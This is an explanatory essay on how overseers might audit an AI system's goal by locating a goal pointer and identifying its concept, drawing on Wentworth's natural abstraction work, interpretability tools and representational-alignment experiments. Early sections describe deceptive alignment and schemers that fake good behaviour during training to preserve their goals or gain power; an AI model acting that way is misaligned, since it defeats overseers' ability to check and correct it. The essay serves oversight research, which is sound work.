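# How concepts shared by AI systems and people would make an AI's goals cheap to check

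## What is a goal pointer, and what does checking one involve?

A goal pointer is the part of an AI system that marks something in the system's model of the world as the thing to pursue. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue what people want. Some alignment researchers hope that people will be able to check an advanced system's goal by finding the pointer inside the system, seeing which concept it picks out, and deciding whether that concept is the right one. This takes less work if the overseers share the concept with the system, because they only need to recognise it. Otherwise, someone has to work out what the concept is before anyone can judge whether it makes a good goal.

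Developers need such a check because they do not write a system's goals in by hand. They choose an objective function, which scores the system's outputs, and a training procedure adjusts the system's parameters, often billions of numbers, to improve the score. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) raised the possibility that such training produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. Training would then have produced that goal, which researchers call the mesa-objective, without guaranteeing that it matches the objective function.

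*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Evan Hubinger, 2022) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a gold coin in a video game. The coin always sat at the edge of the screen during training, and the agent learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Moving the coin exposes the mistake, but Hubinger worries most about a system for which no such test works. This system has a goal other than the intended one, and it understands the training process well enough to predict that bad behaviour would lead to changes in that goal, so during training it behaves exactly as a well-aligned system would. Hubinger calls this deceptive alignment. Developers cannot tell whether they have built such a system by watching its behaviour in training, which is why he puts so much weight on tools for looking at the internals.

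### The goal-slot picture

Hubinger used a deliberately simple picture of a system with three parts to compare the goals that training might produce. A world model represents what exists and predicts what will happen. An optimization procedure, or planner, works out which actions would bring about a given outcome. The mesa-objective determines which outcome the planner aims for. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Simplicity arguments*, calls the place that holds the mesa-objective the "goal slot". Hubinger reasoned that any capable system needs much the same world model and planner, so systems with different goals should differ mainly in what fills the slot. He did not necessarily expect real models to look like this, and whether trained networks contain parts this cleanly separated is an empirical question.

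In the coin game, the slot might at first hold a rough detector for gold coins, formed early in training. The world model keeps improving, because a better model of the world helps with almost every task, and at some point it contains a much better concept of a gold coin. Hubinger argued that training could then improve the score by replacing the detector with a pointer, which is a connection from the planner to the concept in the world model. As Carlsmith puts it, the slot now amounts to "go for that", and the system does not have to store the concept a second time.

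A pointer can be tiny compared with the concept it picks out. Carlsmith doubts that anyone should rely on this picture, but some of his rough bounds illustrate the scale. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Then a concept of that kind takes up about a million parameters at most. If the world model holds 2^50 concepts, a generous estimate of roughly a quadrillion, fifty bits are enough to give each one its own address. Extracting those fifty bits would show where in the world model to look, but would not yet reveal what is there.

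The running example here is a system whose goal slot points at its concept of a human, and whose planner works to keep at least one such thing alive. *Alignment Targets and The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2023) gives this as an example of a modest target. Any details about anatomy, speech or descent are in the world model, not the slot, and the goal inherits them in whatever form training left them. If the system's concept of a human covers convincing digital imitations of dead people, a server full of imitations meets the goal.

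### The pointers problem

The people who check this goal also have a concept of a human, and it isn't obvious what would make the two concepts the same. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, describes the general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He observes that people mostly value things like trees, cars and other people, which they don't sense directly. When someone sees a tree, for example, their mind infers it from the light that reaches their eyes. Statisticians call a variable latent if a model infers it rather than observing it. On Wentworth's account, then, what people value is a function of latent variables in their own models of the world.

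He makes this precise by modelling a person as a textbook decision-maker. The agent has a causal model over variables X, most of them latent, and a utility function u(X). It picks the action A that maximises E[u(X) | do(A)], the utility it expects if it takes that action. The agent calculates only the expectation, but it cares about u(X) at the true values of X. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago wants the friend to actually be living happily somewhere, not just to believe it, even though they may never find out. People also care about the happiness of strangers they will never meet or even think about, so much of what their values depend on never enters any calculation they make.

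This makes values hard to hand over to another system. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world has a genocide in a country that gets little attention. Few of the pictures show it, so people rank that world about as high as a similar one without the genocide. When a picture shows mass graves, it probably comes from a news broadcast, and people rank it low. The AI may conclude that people prefer that genocides go unreported, because it has fitted their estimates of u(X), although they wanted u(X) itself to be high.

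Some of the variables in X may also have no counterpart outside the person's head, a problem that better pictures would not fix. Wentworth's example is somebody who values the happiness of ghosts. That person wants ghosts to actually be happy, but ghosts do not exist, so an AI with an accurate model of the world has no variable that the wish could refer to. By contrast, Wentworth thinks even an alien with a radically different model could pick out the concept of a tree, because the pattern recurs all over the Earth and an observer can learn something about other trees by examining one.

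The pointers problem is to say which latent variables in one model correspond to something in the world or in another model, what they correspond to, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth sees a dilemma for any AI meant to help a person. If the AI adopts the person's model, its predictions may be poor, but if it keeps its own, that model may lack the variables the person's values depend on.

The word "pointer" has two senses in this literature. Hubinger's pointer links a goal slot to a concept inside the same system, and that concept is the pointer's referent. Wentworth's pointers link a concept to whatever it stands for outside the mind, which he calls the "referent". Checking the system in the example means finding out both which concept the slot points to and whether that concept covers the same creatures as the overseers' concept of a human.

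### Editing the slot and reading it

If researchers could locate and understand a system's concepts, they might not need to check its goal, because they could set it. Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". (Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained networks.) The proposal assumes that the system has formed an internal concept of something that would make a good target, such as what the user intends, and that it contains a general-purpose search process, a planner that works for whatever goal it receives. Researchers would then identify both and rewire the search process to aim at the concept.

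Wentworth argued that setting the slot directly would solve inner alignment, which is getting the system's actual goal to match the one its developers chose. Developers would still have to solve outer alignment, which is choosing a goal that people would be glad to see pursued. He acknowledged that researchers would probably have to compose the target out of several of the system's concepts and repeat the operation during training. He guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express in a system's internal language than "human values". He did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) still has retargeting the search as the plan's final step, and treats an unfinished theory of abstraction as the main obstacle.

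An audit uses the same knowledge as retargeting, but the auditor only reads the slot and doesn't write to it. The auditor therefore doesn't need to be able to edit the system's internal logic cleanly, which *Alignment Targets* lists as a separate requirement from translating that logic and knowing what its variables mean. Auditing is harder in one respect, though, because the auditor has to interpret whatever concept training put in the slot, whereas an engineer who retargets a search can choose one that people understand well. The slot may contain the concept of a human, or a concept that no human language has a word for.

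### The three steps of an audit

An auditor first has to find the pointer. In the simplified picture this means locating the slot, and in a real network it means finding whatever internal state determines what the planner aims for. Many concepts will be active while a system plans, most of them because they are useful for prediction. For example, a system that guards humans and a system that hunts them both need a good concept of a human. So the auditor has to show that a concept serves as a goal, for instance by altering the suspected pointer and seeing whether the system starts to pursue something else.

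Once the auditor has an address in the world model, the next step is to identify the referent, meaning what the concept at that address covers. Wentworth, in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), stresses that such translation has two sides. Researchers need to know which structures in the network act as its units of meaning, and he thinks they go wrong when they just assume these are single neurons, directions, or anything else that is easy to measure. They also need a reliable way to write down the human concept. An English label such as "human" is enough only if someone has checked that the network's concept matches what a reader will take the label to mean, including in odd cases like the imitations on the server.

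Last, someone has to judge whether pursuing the referent is what people want. This is the outer alignment question again, and even a perfect answer to the second step doesn't settle it. For example, a planner with the goal of keeping at least one human alive could have exactly the ordinary concept of a human and still meet the goal by keeping a single prisoner in a sealed room.

The first two steps depend on reading a network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes an input. A feature is a direction in the space of those numbers, or a single unit, that tracks some property of the input. Researchers on this subject repeatedly use two tools to find features.

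A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to predict a labelled property. To build one for "human", researchers would gather inputs with and without people in them, record the activations h for each, and fit weights w so that the weighted sum w·h is high when a person is present. If the probe works on new inputs, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it, and a feature the network doesn't act on could mislead an auditor looking for its goal. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe for the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into component features and deleted some of them. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Deleting equally large sets that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting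 random sets flipped 1%.

A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a second network trained to rewrite activations in terms of a large learned dictionary of directions, using only a few entries at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual form. An encoder turns an activation h into a list of coefficients z, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as b + Dz. The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and b is a constant offset. Training penalises both rebuilding error and lack of sparsity in z. Because few entries are active on any one input, a person can look at the inputs that activate an entry and guess what it tracks. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat that guess as a hypothesis to test against unseen examples and near misses. For "human", the near misses might be mannequins and chimpanzees.

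*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that a dictionary may need tens to hundreds of millions of features to fully separate the activations of the largest models. Dictionaries can also miss information. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a study of a particle physics network, probes recovered information about morphology even though no single dictionary entry passed the tests for it.

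Both tools rely on a person to recognise the concept. A probe can only look for a property that somebody was able to label, so people must already have the concept. A sparse autoencoder may find an entry for something nobody has thought of, but a person still has to identify it.

*Alignment Targets* illustrates how describing a goal takes more work when one side lacks a concept. Suppose engineers want to write "at least one living human" into a system that has concepts for feathers and for walking on two legs but none for humans. They could try "featherless biped", the definition traditionally attributed to Plato. A plucked chicken also fits, so they add "and not a chicken", but they can't be sure that no other exceptions are needed. If the system shared the concept of a human, the description would need only one item. An auditor who must spell out the system's concept in human terms faces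 the same problem in reverse. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, that many different kinds of mind form much the same high-level concepts, implies that these long descriptions should seldom be necessary. The claim to test is that the second step of the audit takes little work when people and an AI system share the concept in the goal slot, because the auditor only has to recognise the referent, without first learning a new concept.

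## Why would shared concepts make the check cheap?

Counting the bits of information an auditor needs with and without a shared concept is one way to estimate how much easier the concept makes the check. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

### A short pointer can pick out a large concept

Carlsmith's bounds, fifty bits for a pointer and about a million parameters for a concept like honesty, come from a different debate, about whether training favours schemers because their goals can be simpler. Schemers are systems that fake good behaviour in training to get power. He concluded that the saving from simpler goals is probably tiny. If each parameter holds one bit, a fifty-bit pointer takes up one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network. Leaving out the whole concept of honesty would save only about a millionth, and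 a schemer would need that concept anyway. The relevant quantity is therefore how much a goal adds to a world model that already contains the concept.

A deliberately artificial example from the same discussion shows that the size of a concept is only weakly linked to the size of the pointer to it. Suppose a system keeps its concepts in a database, with the simplest ones first. "Pleasure" takes 23 parameters to store and sits at location 15. "Wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty, takes 10,000 parameters and sits at location 125,355. Written in binary, these locations take 4 and 17 bits, so a concept hundreds of times larger needs a pointer only 13 bits longer. In a real network, the parameters that store a concept might also guide behaviour, leaving no separate address to read.

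Even when a concept has an address, location 125,355 might hold something else after another training run, just as the same shelf number leads to different books in different libraries. A fifty-bit pointer could lead to a harmless concept or a terrible one.

The length of a concept's shortest description depends on the language used, as with the featherless biped. Theorists often ignore this because changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. Carlsmith isn't sure when it is safe to ignore that constant. It clearly isn't safe in an audit, because the description has to use concepts the auditor already has, and a concept that takes one word in the system's terms may take thousands in human terms.

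### Twenty tests or ten thousand bits

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that people and an AI system share 2^20 concepts, or about a million, which is roughly twice the number of words in Webster's unabridged dictionary. The auditor knows that the goal pointer picks out one of these concepts, but not which one.

For each test, the auditor gives the system an input and checks whether the concept in the slot becomes active. For example, a photograph of a mannequin would help to separate "human" from "human-shaped object". In an ideal test, half of the remaining candidates would respond to the input, so either result halves the list. Twenty of these tests would reduce a list of 2^20 concepts, about a million, to one. Doubling the number of shared concepts adds only one test, so a list of 2^50 would need 50.

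Now suppose that people lack the concept and can express it only by combining 500 concepts that they do have. Naming each of these takes 20 bits, so naming all 500 takes 500 × 20 = 10,000 bits. This figure is rough because the list can be about 3,800 bits shorter if order doesn't matter, but a definition must also include how the concepts combine. An auditor would need roughly 10,000 yes-or-no tests to recover the definition.

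Ten thousand bits is a little over a kilobyte, less than a page of text, so writing the definition down is easy. The harder work is finding the right 500 ingredients and then understanding the result well enough to judge it as a goal, unless people can learn the new concept and treat it as a single item. Counting bits leaves out most of this work. For example, the plucked chicken adds only one 20-bit ingredient to the definition of a human, but somebody had to think of that counterexample.

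The figure of 20 tests also relies on two generous assumptions, that no test gives a wrong answer and that the auditor can always find an input that halves the list. If the auditor instead chose pictures at random, and each concept applied to 1% of pictures, each picture would provide about 0.08 bits of information on average, and the auditor would need about 250 pictures instead of 20.

The example also assumes that the system's concept is on the shared list, which the tests can't confirm. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form 2^20 patterns, and each pattern matches one item on the list, so the procedure always ends with exactly one name, whether or not it is right. Suppose the system that works to keep at least one human alive has a concept that covers both humans and convincing digital imitations. That concept would produce the same twenty answers as "human" unless one of the tests involved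 an imitation.

Further tests reduce this risk but don't remove it. If the system's concept and the human one differ on 1% of the inputs that the auditor samples from, 300 random tests have about a 95% chance of revealing a difference. If they differ on one input in a million, reaching the same chance takes about three million tests. These figures don't cover situations the auditor can't sample, such as those involving technologies that nobody has built yet.

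### Learning a word from a few examples

The way children learn words is some evidence that matching concepts can be this easy. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn new words from only a handful of examples. They infer that babies do nearly all the work of identifying what a word might refer to before they hear it.

*Towards a less bullshit model of semantics*, a post by the same two researchers, gives the argument in more detail. Suppose a child receives a million bits of visual input, and "apple" could refer to any yes-or-no function of that input. Specifying one such function would mean giving its answer for each of the 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, so the child would need 2^1,000,000 bits, far more than there are atoms in the known universe. Since a few examples are enough to learn the word, the child must be choosing from a far smaller set of meanings.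 In the post's simplest model, a learner first sorts its observations into clusters without any labels. If the clusters don't overlap much, the learner then needs only about one labelled example from each to learn which word goes with which cluster.

The million shared concepts from earlier show why so few examples could be enough. Suppose again that each concept applies to 1% of scenes, independently of the others. When a parent says "apple", the scene rules out about 99% of the candidates and leaves about 10,500. A second scene leaves about 105, and a third about one. Examples where the concept applies are much more informative than random ones, and an auditor can look for them by searching for inputs that activate the concept in the slot.

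Real concepts aren't independent, though. Every dalmatian is also a dog, so no number of dalmatians can rule out "dog" as the meaning of a word. *Word learning as category formation* describes experiments in which people who saw a single dalmatian with a new label most often extended the label to all dogs. People who saw several examples chose a narrower category, such as dalmatians only. Some researchers explain this as Bayesian inference, because seeing only dalmatians would be a suspicious coincidence if the word meant "dog". The article argues that other explanations are possible.

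Whichever explanation is right, people seem to share a default about how broad a word's meaning is. An auditor may need a similar default for an AI's concepts. If a concept becomes active for several photographs of adults, it could be "adult", "human" or "primate". Training may not have given the system people's likely preference for "human", so the auditor would also have to test the concept on photographs of children and chimpanzees.

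Children also get help that an auditor doesn't. Bohn, Tessler and colleagues (2021), in *How young children integrate information sources to infer the meaning of words*, found that a model accurately predicted word learning at ages two to five by assuming that children combine several sources of information, including what they already know and the context in which they hear a word. An auditor reading a network's activations has no cooperative speaker to help. More importantly, children learn words from other people, who have similar brains and live in similar surroundings. So although word learning shows that two minds can match concepts with little effort, it doesn't show that a person and an AI system can.

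### How the cost rises with disagreement

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) studied what happens when two minds represent the world in only partly similar ways. They imagine a sixteenth-century alchemist meeting a modern chemist. Both know the same materials well, but the alchemist would probably learn little from watching the chemist run reactions, because the two represent the world so differently.

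The paper defines representational alignment as the share of questions of the form "is *a* closer to *b* than to *c*?" on which two agents agree. In its theoretical set-up, Alice and Bob both know *n* objects, which they represent in *d* dimensions. Alice sees a new object, and Bob has to work out where it belongs among the others from her answers to comparison questions. If the two agree perfectly, Bob needs on the order of *d* log *n* answers.

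If they disagree on a fraction ε of comparisons, Alice's answers reach Bob as if through a noisy line that flips each bit with probability ε. Information theory gives the capacity of such a line, meaning the useful information that each transmitted bit can carry:

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

Bob now needs on the order of (*d* log *n*)/C answers. For the audit example, dividing the 20 tests needed in the ideal case by the capacity C gives a rough estimate of how many tests would be needed with noise.

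| Disagreement (ε) | Answers needed per useful bit | Tests to identify one of 2^20 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 20 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 38 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 72 |
| 30% | 8.4 | 170 |
| 40% | 34 | 690 |
| 45% | 138 | 2,770 |

On these figures, the check remains practical even if the concepts match imperfectly. Disagreement on a tenth of comparisons roughly doubles the number needed, which becomes very large only when agreement is close to chance. But the formula treats disagreements as random and independent. An AI's concept might instead agree with the human one almost everywhere but differ on every case involving digital imitations. Repeating tests on ordinary cases would not correct that error.

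In the theory, Bob can also do well if he knows that he disagrees with Alice on most comparisons, because he can reverse all her answers. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore predicted a U-shaped curve, with the slowest learning at medium alignment.

They tested this on 491 computer vision models, using over 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They gave each model between 1 and 80 labelled examples per category from CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday images, and measured how well it classified the rest. At every number of examples, the five models that best matched people's judgments did far better than the five worst matches and the five closest to the average. The five closest to the average did worst. How closely a model matched people predicted about 20% of the variation in performance with a single example per category. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing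 and weaker still for handwritten digits, which looked least like the images in the similarity judgments.

These results support the claim that a close match reduces the number of examples needed, but the evidence for the theory's U-shape is less direct. The theory puts the low point at chance agreement, whereas the researchers defined the middle as the average of the models they tested. The results also show that a model can learn human categories quickly without representing images as people do. Every model in the BEiT family had very low alignment but learned well from few examples. So an auditor can't infer that a system shares human concepts just because it learns human labels easily.

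Existing models differ in many ways besides the match, so comparing them doesn't show whether the match itself causes the improvement. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) describes a more direct test, in which researchers adjusted vision models to fit human similarity judgments and reported benefits for few-shot learning.

### Experiments on teaching

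In the vision experiments, a machine learns from labels that people supply, whereas in an audit a person has to learn which concept the machine is using. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment closer to an audit, with simulated teachers and 480 human learners.

Each learner saw a grid of either blank cells or stick-figure dinosaurs, divided into hidden categories. The teacher revealed one labelled example from each category, and the learner guessed the other labels. To weaken the match between teacher and learner, the researchers shuffled the items on the teacher's copy of the grid. An example at the centre of a category on the teacher's grid could then be at the edge of that category on the learner's.

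Learners generally did better with a more closely aligned teacher, and the benefit was large enough to outweigh many errors by the teacher. A teacher with no errors and an alignment of 0.3 produced about the same results as one with a 40% error rate and an alignment of 0.8. The researchers simulated the errors afterwards by changing the correct answers and rescoring the guesses, so no learner was taught by an inaccurate teacher.

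The results were less clear when each category filled one column of the grid. For blank cells, the correlation between alignment and accuracy was 0.59, which was not statistically significant. Many people filled in other patterns, apparently because they didn't expect categories to look like columns. So even a teacher whose grid matches the learners' can mislead them if they expect categories to look different, as in the dalmatian example.

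In separate simulations, a teacher chose examples for a whole class of students with different representations. Accuracy was high with one student, fell quickly as the class grew, and then levelled off. Something similar could happen in an audit with many overseers, because an explanation that fits one person's concepts may fit another's less well.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, measured how many rounds of feedback an agent needed before it reliably chose the best action. In over 2,300 simulated runs, the agent repeatedly chose one of ten actions and received a score for how moral it was. It started with a table of how similar the actions were to one another, which the researchers corrupted to varying degrees. The agent needed fewer rounds when the table was better, with correlations between table quality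 and rounds needed of −0.61 to −0.74 across three learning algorithms. Below a certain table quality, an algorithm that ignored similarity did better.

The researchers then replaced the simulated scores with human ratings of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper. Two hundred people rated the actions on ten scales, including morality and honesty, and another 200 judged how similar the actions were. Agents used similarity tables from 20 language models. Agents whose tables more closely matched the human similarity judgments generally did better on actions they hadn't practised. For morality, the correlation between closeness of match and average score on new actions was 0.63. A closer match did not help agents generalise on difficulty, perhaps because people vary in what they find hard.

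In a control experiment, an agent with the human table made about 38 immoral choices in 1,000 rounds, while an agent whose table compared only the lengths of the written descriptions made 594. When the researchers rewarded the agents for description length instead, the agent with the length table did better during training. So human concepts make human values easier to learn, but they don't make learning easier in general.

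These agents were much simpler than current AI systems. When the researchers had nine chat models choose actions directly, most averaged less than one immoral choice per run. That left little room for a better match to help, and the correlation between the quality of the match and the average score was only 0.1.

### Confident answers from the wrong concepts

An observer who wrongly assumes shared concepts can also reach a wrong conclusion quickly. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) give the example of Alice, who wants coffee. She prefers a bakery inside a courtyard but doesn't realise she could reach it through an unlocked building, so she goes to a fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the route will conclude that she prefers fast food.

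The researchers turned this into a set of mazes and compared two programs that infer a person's goal from their path. The first assumed that the person understood the maze correctly, while the second also considered that they might have missed the shortcuts. In the hardest case, the person preferred a pink goal but could reach it without a shortcut in only one of three mazes. Given the same paths, the first program confidently inferred the wrong goal and the second inferred the right one.

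Rane and colleagues also bound the loss from the mistake. It can be as large as γR/(1 − γ)² times the mismatch between the real task and the person's model of it, where R is the largest possible reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. The multiplier is 90R when γ is 0.9 and 9,900R when γ is 0.99, so a small mismatch can cause a very large loss when the distant future matters.

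When 100 people watched replays of the same paths, their judgments were closer to those of the program that allowed for a misunderstanding. The viewers considered both what the person in the maze knew and what the person wanted. An auditor could take a similar precaution by treating "none of our concepts" as a possible answer from the start. This would make a false match less likely, but the auditor would need more tests before accepting that the concept in the slot is "human".

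## When does theory guarantee that one mind's concept exists in another's?

The more that minds have in common, the less often an auditor should expect the answer "none of our concepts". If Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is right, that answer should be rare. An abstraction is a summary of a thing that leaves out most of its detail and keeps what helps predict other parts of the world.

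### The three claims

Wentworth set out the hypothesis in three parts in a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. He holds that a short summary of a thing can capture nearly all the information about it that matters far away. He also holds that the structure of the world leads many kinds of mind to the same summaries, which he calls natural abstractions, and that most human concepts are among them.

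A water bottle contains an astronomical number of particles, but six numbers are enough to give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. Most of the remaining detail has no predictable effect across the room, because noise drowns it out on the way. Wentworth's telephone theorem makes this precise for great distances. If an object is surrounded by nested shells, its influence on the outside world has to cross every shell in turn. Each crossing can lose information about the object but can't restore any, so the amount that survives must eventually level off. After that, the remaining information must cross each new shell almost perfectly. What survives can depend on direction. If a house broadcasts an episode of *The Simpsons* through a directional aerial, the episode reaches places in the beam but not places behind the house.

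The theorem is about the world rather than minds, and Wentworth said in the interview that his mathematics did not yet address which minds would converge. His earlier *Alignment By Default* (2020) gives an informal reason to expect convergence. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict the forest very well. It would contain trees as the forest does, but nothing in it would identify them as trees, so good predictions alone don't give a system the concept of a tree. Real systems can't move that much information, so they have to rely on summaries that stay useful at a distance. Wentworth noted that various networks trained only for prediction had a single neuron or direction that tracked trees.

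Human values are a harder case. Wentworth argued in the same post that "human" is a natural abstraction, as "tree" is, and that humans have values much as trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would contain a simple embedding of human values, a short way to pick them out of the model. If they did, he gave a 10–20% chance that training would then lead a system to pursue those values. He put the overall chance of getting an aligned system this way at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

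He later narrowed the 70% claim to the hypothesis itself and the naturalness of the things people care about, such as trees and other people. By then he put the narrower claim at 85% or more. He was less certain that human values are natural. Two people can have the same concept of liberty, for example, and disagree about how much safety to give up for it. A goal of keeping at least one human alive requires only that "human" is natural, while a goal of giving people what they value may require more.

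### Two models of the same evidence

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two theories can make the same predictions and still have completely different internal structures. If so, an AI system could predict everything people can predict without having any of their concepts. Wentworth and Lorell ask what has to be true of a concept to rule this out.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a model of two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The agents agree on observables, meaning that both models give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. Each agent also has a latent variable, written Λ, that explains the whole connection between the two parts. To someone who knows Λ, seeing X₁ gives no further help in predicting X₂:

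P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × P[X₂ | Λ]

Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. Alice's latent and Bob's latent can otherwise be as different as they like.

A second condition, redundancy, holds if an observer could work out the latent from either part alone, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across a photograph of it, because almost any small patch of the frame shows the colour. A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

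Temperature is the standard example. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and speeds of all the molecules in two well-separated chunks of gas, in a container that has settled to a single temperature. Measuring either chunk gives the temperature, so the temperature is redundant. Collisions have scrambled everything else, so someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about one chunk by measuring the other. The temperature therefore mediates between them, and both conditions hold to a good approximation.

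An exact natural latent exists only if an observer can compute the same quantity from each part separately and that quantity accounts for the entire connection between the parts. Many connected things have no natural latent. For example, a father's height helps to predict his son's, and their shared genes explain much of the connection, but nobody can infer those genes from either man's height.

### The two theorems

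The first theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant, so Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). For any fixed value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Λ′, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it has one possible value. Each value of Λ therefore fixes the value of Λ′.

Translation is guaranteed if Alice's latent is natural. A natural latent is redundant, and Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so Bob's latent determines Alice's, regardless of what else his contains or how he formed it.

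Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of latent comes with this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by seeing X₁ again. He can also use X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in either case, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Two natural latents for the same observables therefore also determine each other. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains it, and the largest redundant variable, because it contains every other one. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, on intuition and without proof, that a system with limited internal bandwidth will tend to use the smallest mediator, and that a system that can't rely on any single input will tend to track the largest redundant variable. The theorems show when translation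 is possible between two minds that meet the conditions, but they don't show how many minds meet them.

### Two thousand coin flips

Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, so the theorems include error bounds, measured in bits. The redundancy error ε_red is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing only one of the two parts. The mediation error ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known. Someone who knows Λ then has at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ′.

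In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. She doesn't know the bias and initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each flip depends only on the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the two batches and ε_med is 0. Λ′ is the median of the first batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Carol can determine Λ′ from the first batch and guess it with high confidence from the second.

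Her guess leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, about as much as in a yes-or-no question whose likelier answer has a 99.3% chance of being right. Nearly all of it comes from coins close to fair. A thousand flips show the bias to within roughly 0.03 either way, so about 6% of the possible coins are too close to fair for her to tell which side they favor, and each of those leaves about one bit of uncertainty.

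The theorem therefore guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median, or about 0.12 bits. Carol can halve this bound by treating the two batches separately, since the first gives the median without error. The actual uncertainty, calculated directly, is about 0.04 bits.

The example also shows that determination can run in only one direction. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, we know which side will come up more often, but heads would also come up more often if the bias were 0.6, so we can't work out the bias from the majority alone. The median is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because a majority of heads doesn't explain why a second batch will probably have about 900 heads if the first had 900.

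### The guarantee runs one way

If human overseers' concept of a human is natural over some set of observables, and an AI system's latents explain the connection between those observables, then the system's latents determine who counts as human under the overseers' concept. An engineer needs this result to retarget the system's search at that concept.

The guarantee helps an auditor only if the concept the AI's goal refers to is natural and the overseers' own latent variables explain the observations.

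| Task | Concept that must be natural | Whose latents must mediate |
|---|---|---|
| Find a human concept inside the AI system | The human concept | The AI system's |
| Express the AI system's referent in human terms | The referent | The overseers' |

Even if human concepts are natural, an auditor may find that none of them matches an AI's goal. A system could model a gas by tracking every molecule in one chunk. Its model would determine the temperature, as the theorem requires. But if its goal concerned the path of a single molecule, a person who thinks only in terms of temperature would have no matching concept. Similarly, a system might have the ordinary concept of a human in its world model while its goal slot points to some narrower or stranger category nearby.

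Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to make their concepts compatible with theories that nobody has thought of yet, just as Newtonian gravity reappears within general relativity wherever the two make the same predictions. But an older theory may lack concepts found in a newer one, as Newton's theory contained nothing that corresponded to the curvature of spacetime. Similarly, an AI system that understands the world better than people do may share an auditor's concepts but also have others that the auditor lacks.

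### When the AI system predicts better than people

Agreement on observables is the first assumption that may fail. Alice and Bob need to agree only about the particular X₁ and X₂ under discussion, so people and an AI system could satisfy the assumption for the shapes of trees while disagreeing about next year's weather. But a superhuman concept is one that lets a system predict some things better than people can, and the two sides do not agree about those things.

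Suppose two symptoms share a cause that only the AI system has identified. If doctors don't know that the symptoms occur together, agreement on observables fails. If they know this but not why, agreement may hold, but they lack a latent that mediates between the symptoms. In either case, the system's concept of the cause could be natural and still have no counterpart in human medicine.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) shows that near-agreement isn't enough either. In its example, a channel takes in a million bits and puts out a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2^−50, or roughly one in a quadrillion. Their probability distributions are only about 50 bits apart by a standard measure, and seeing 50 output bits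 match the input would bring Bob to even odds. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because he sees no connection to explain. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

Wentworth and Lorell partly fixed this problem by constructing different latents for Alice and Bob. The two agents then agree, to within about 100 bits, on what each value of a latent implies about the channel, but they still disagree strongly about which values to expect. A later addition to the post extends the fix to other cases, but its error bound grows with the number of variables.

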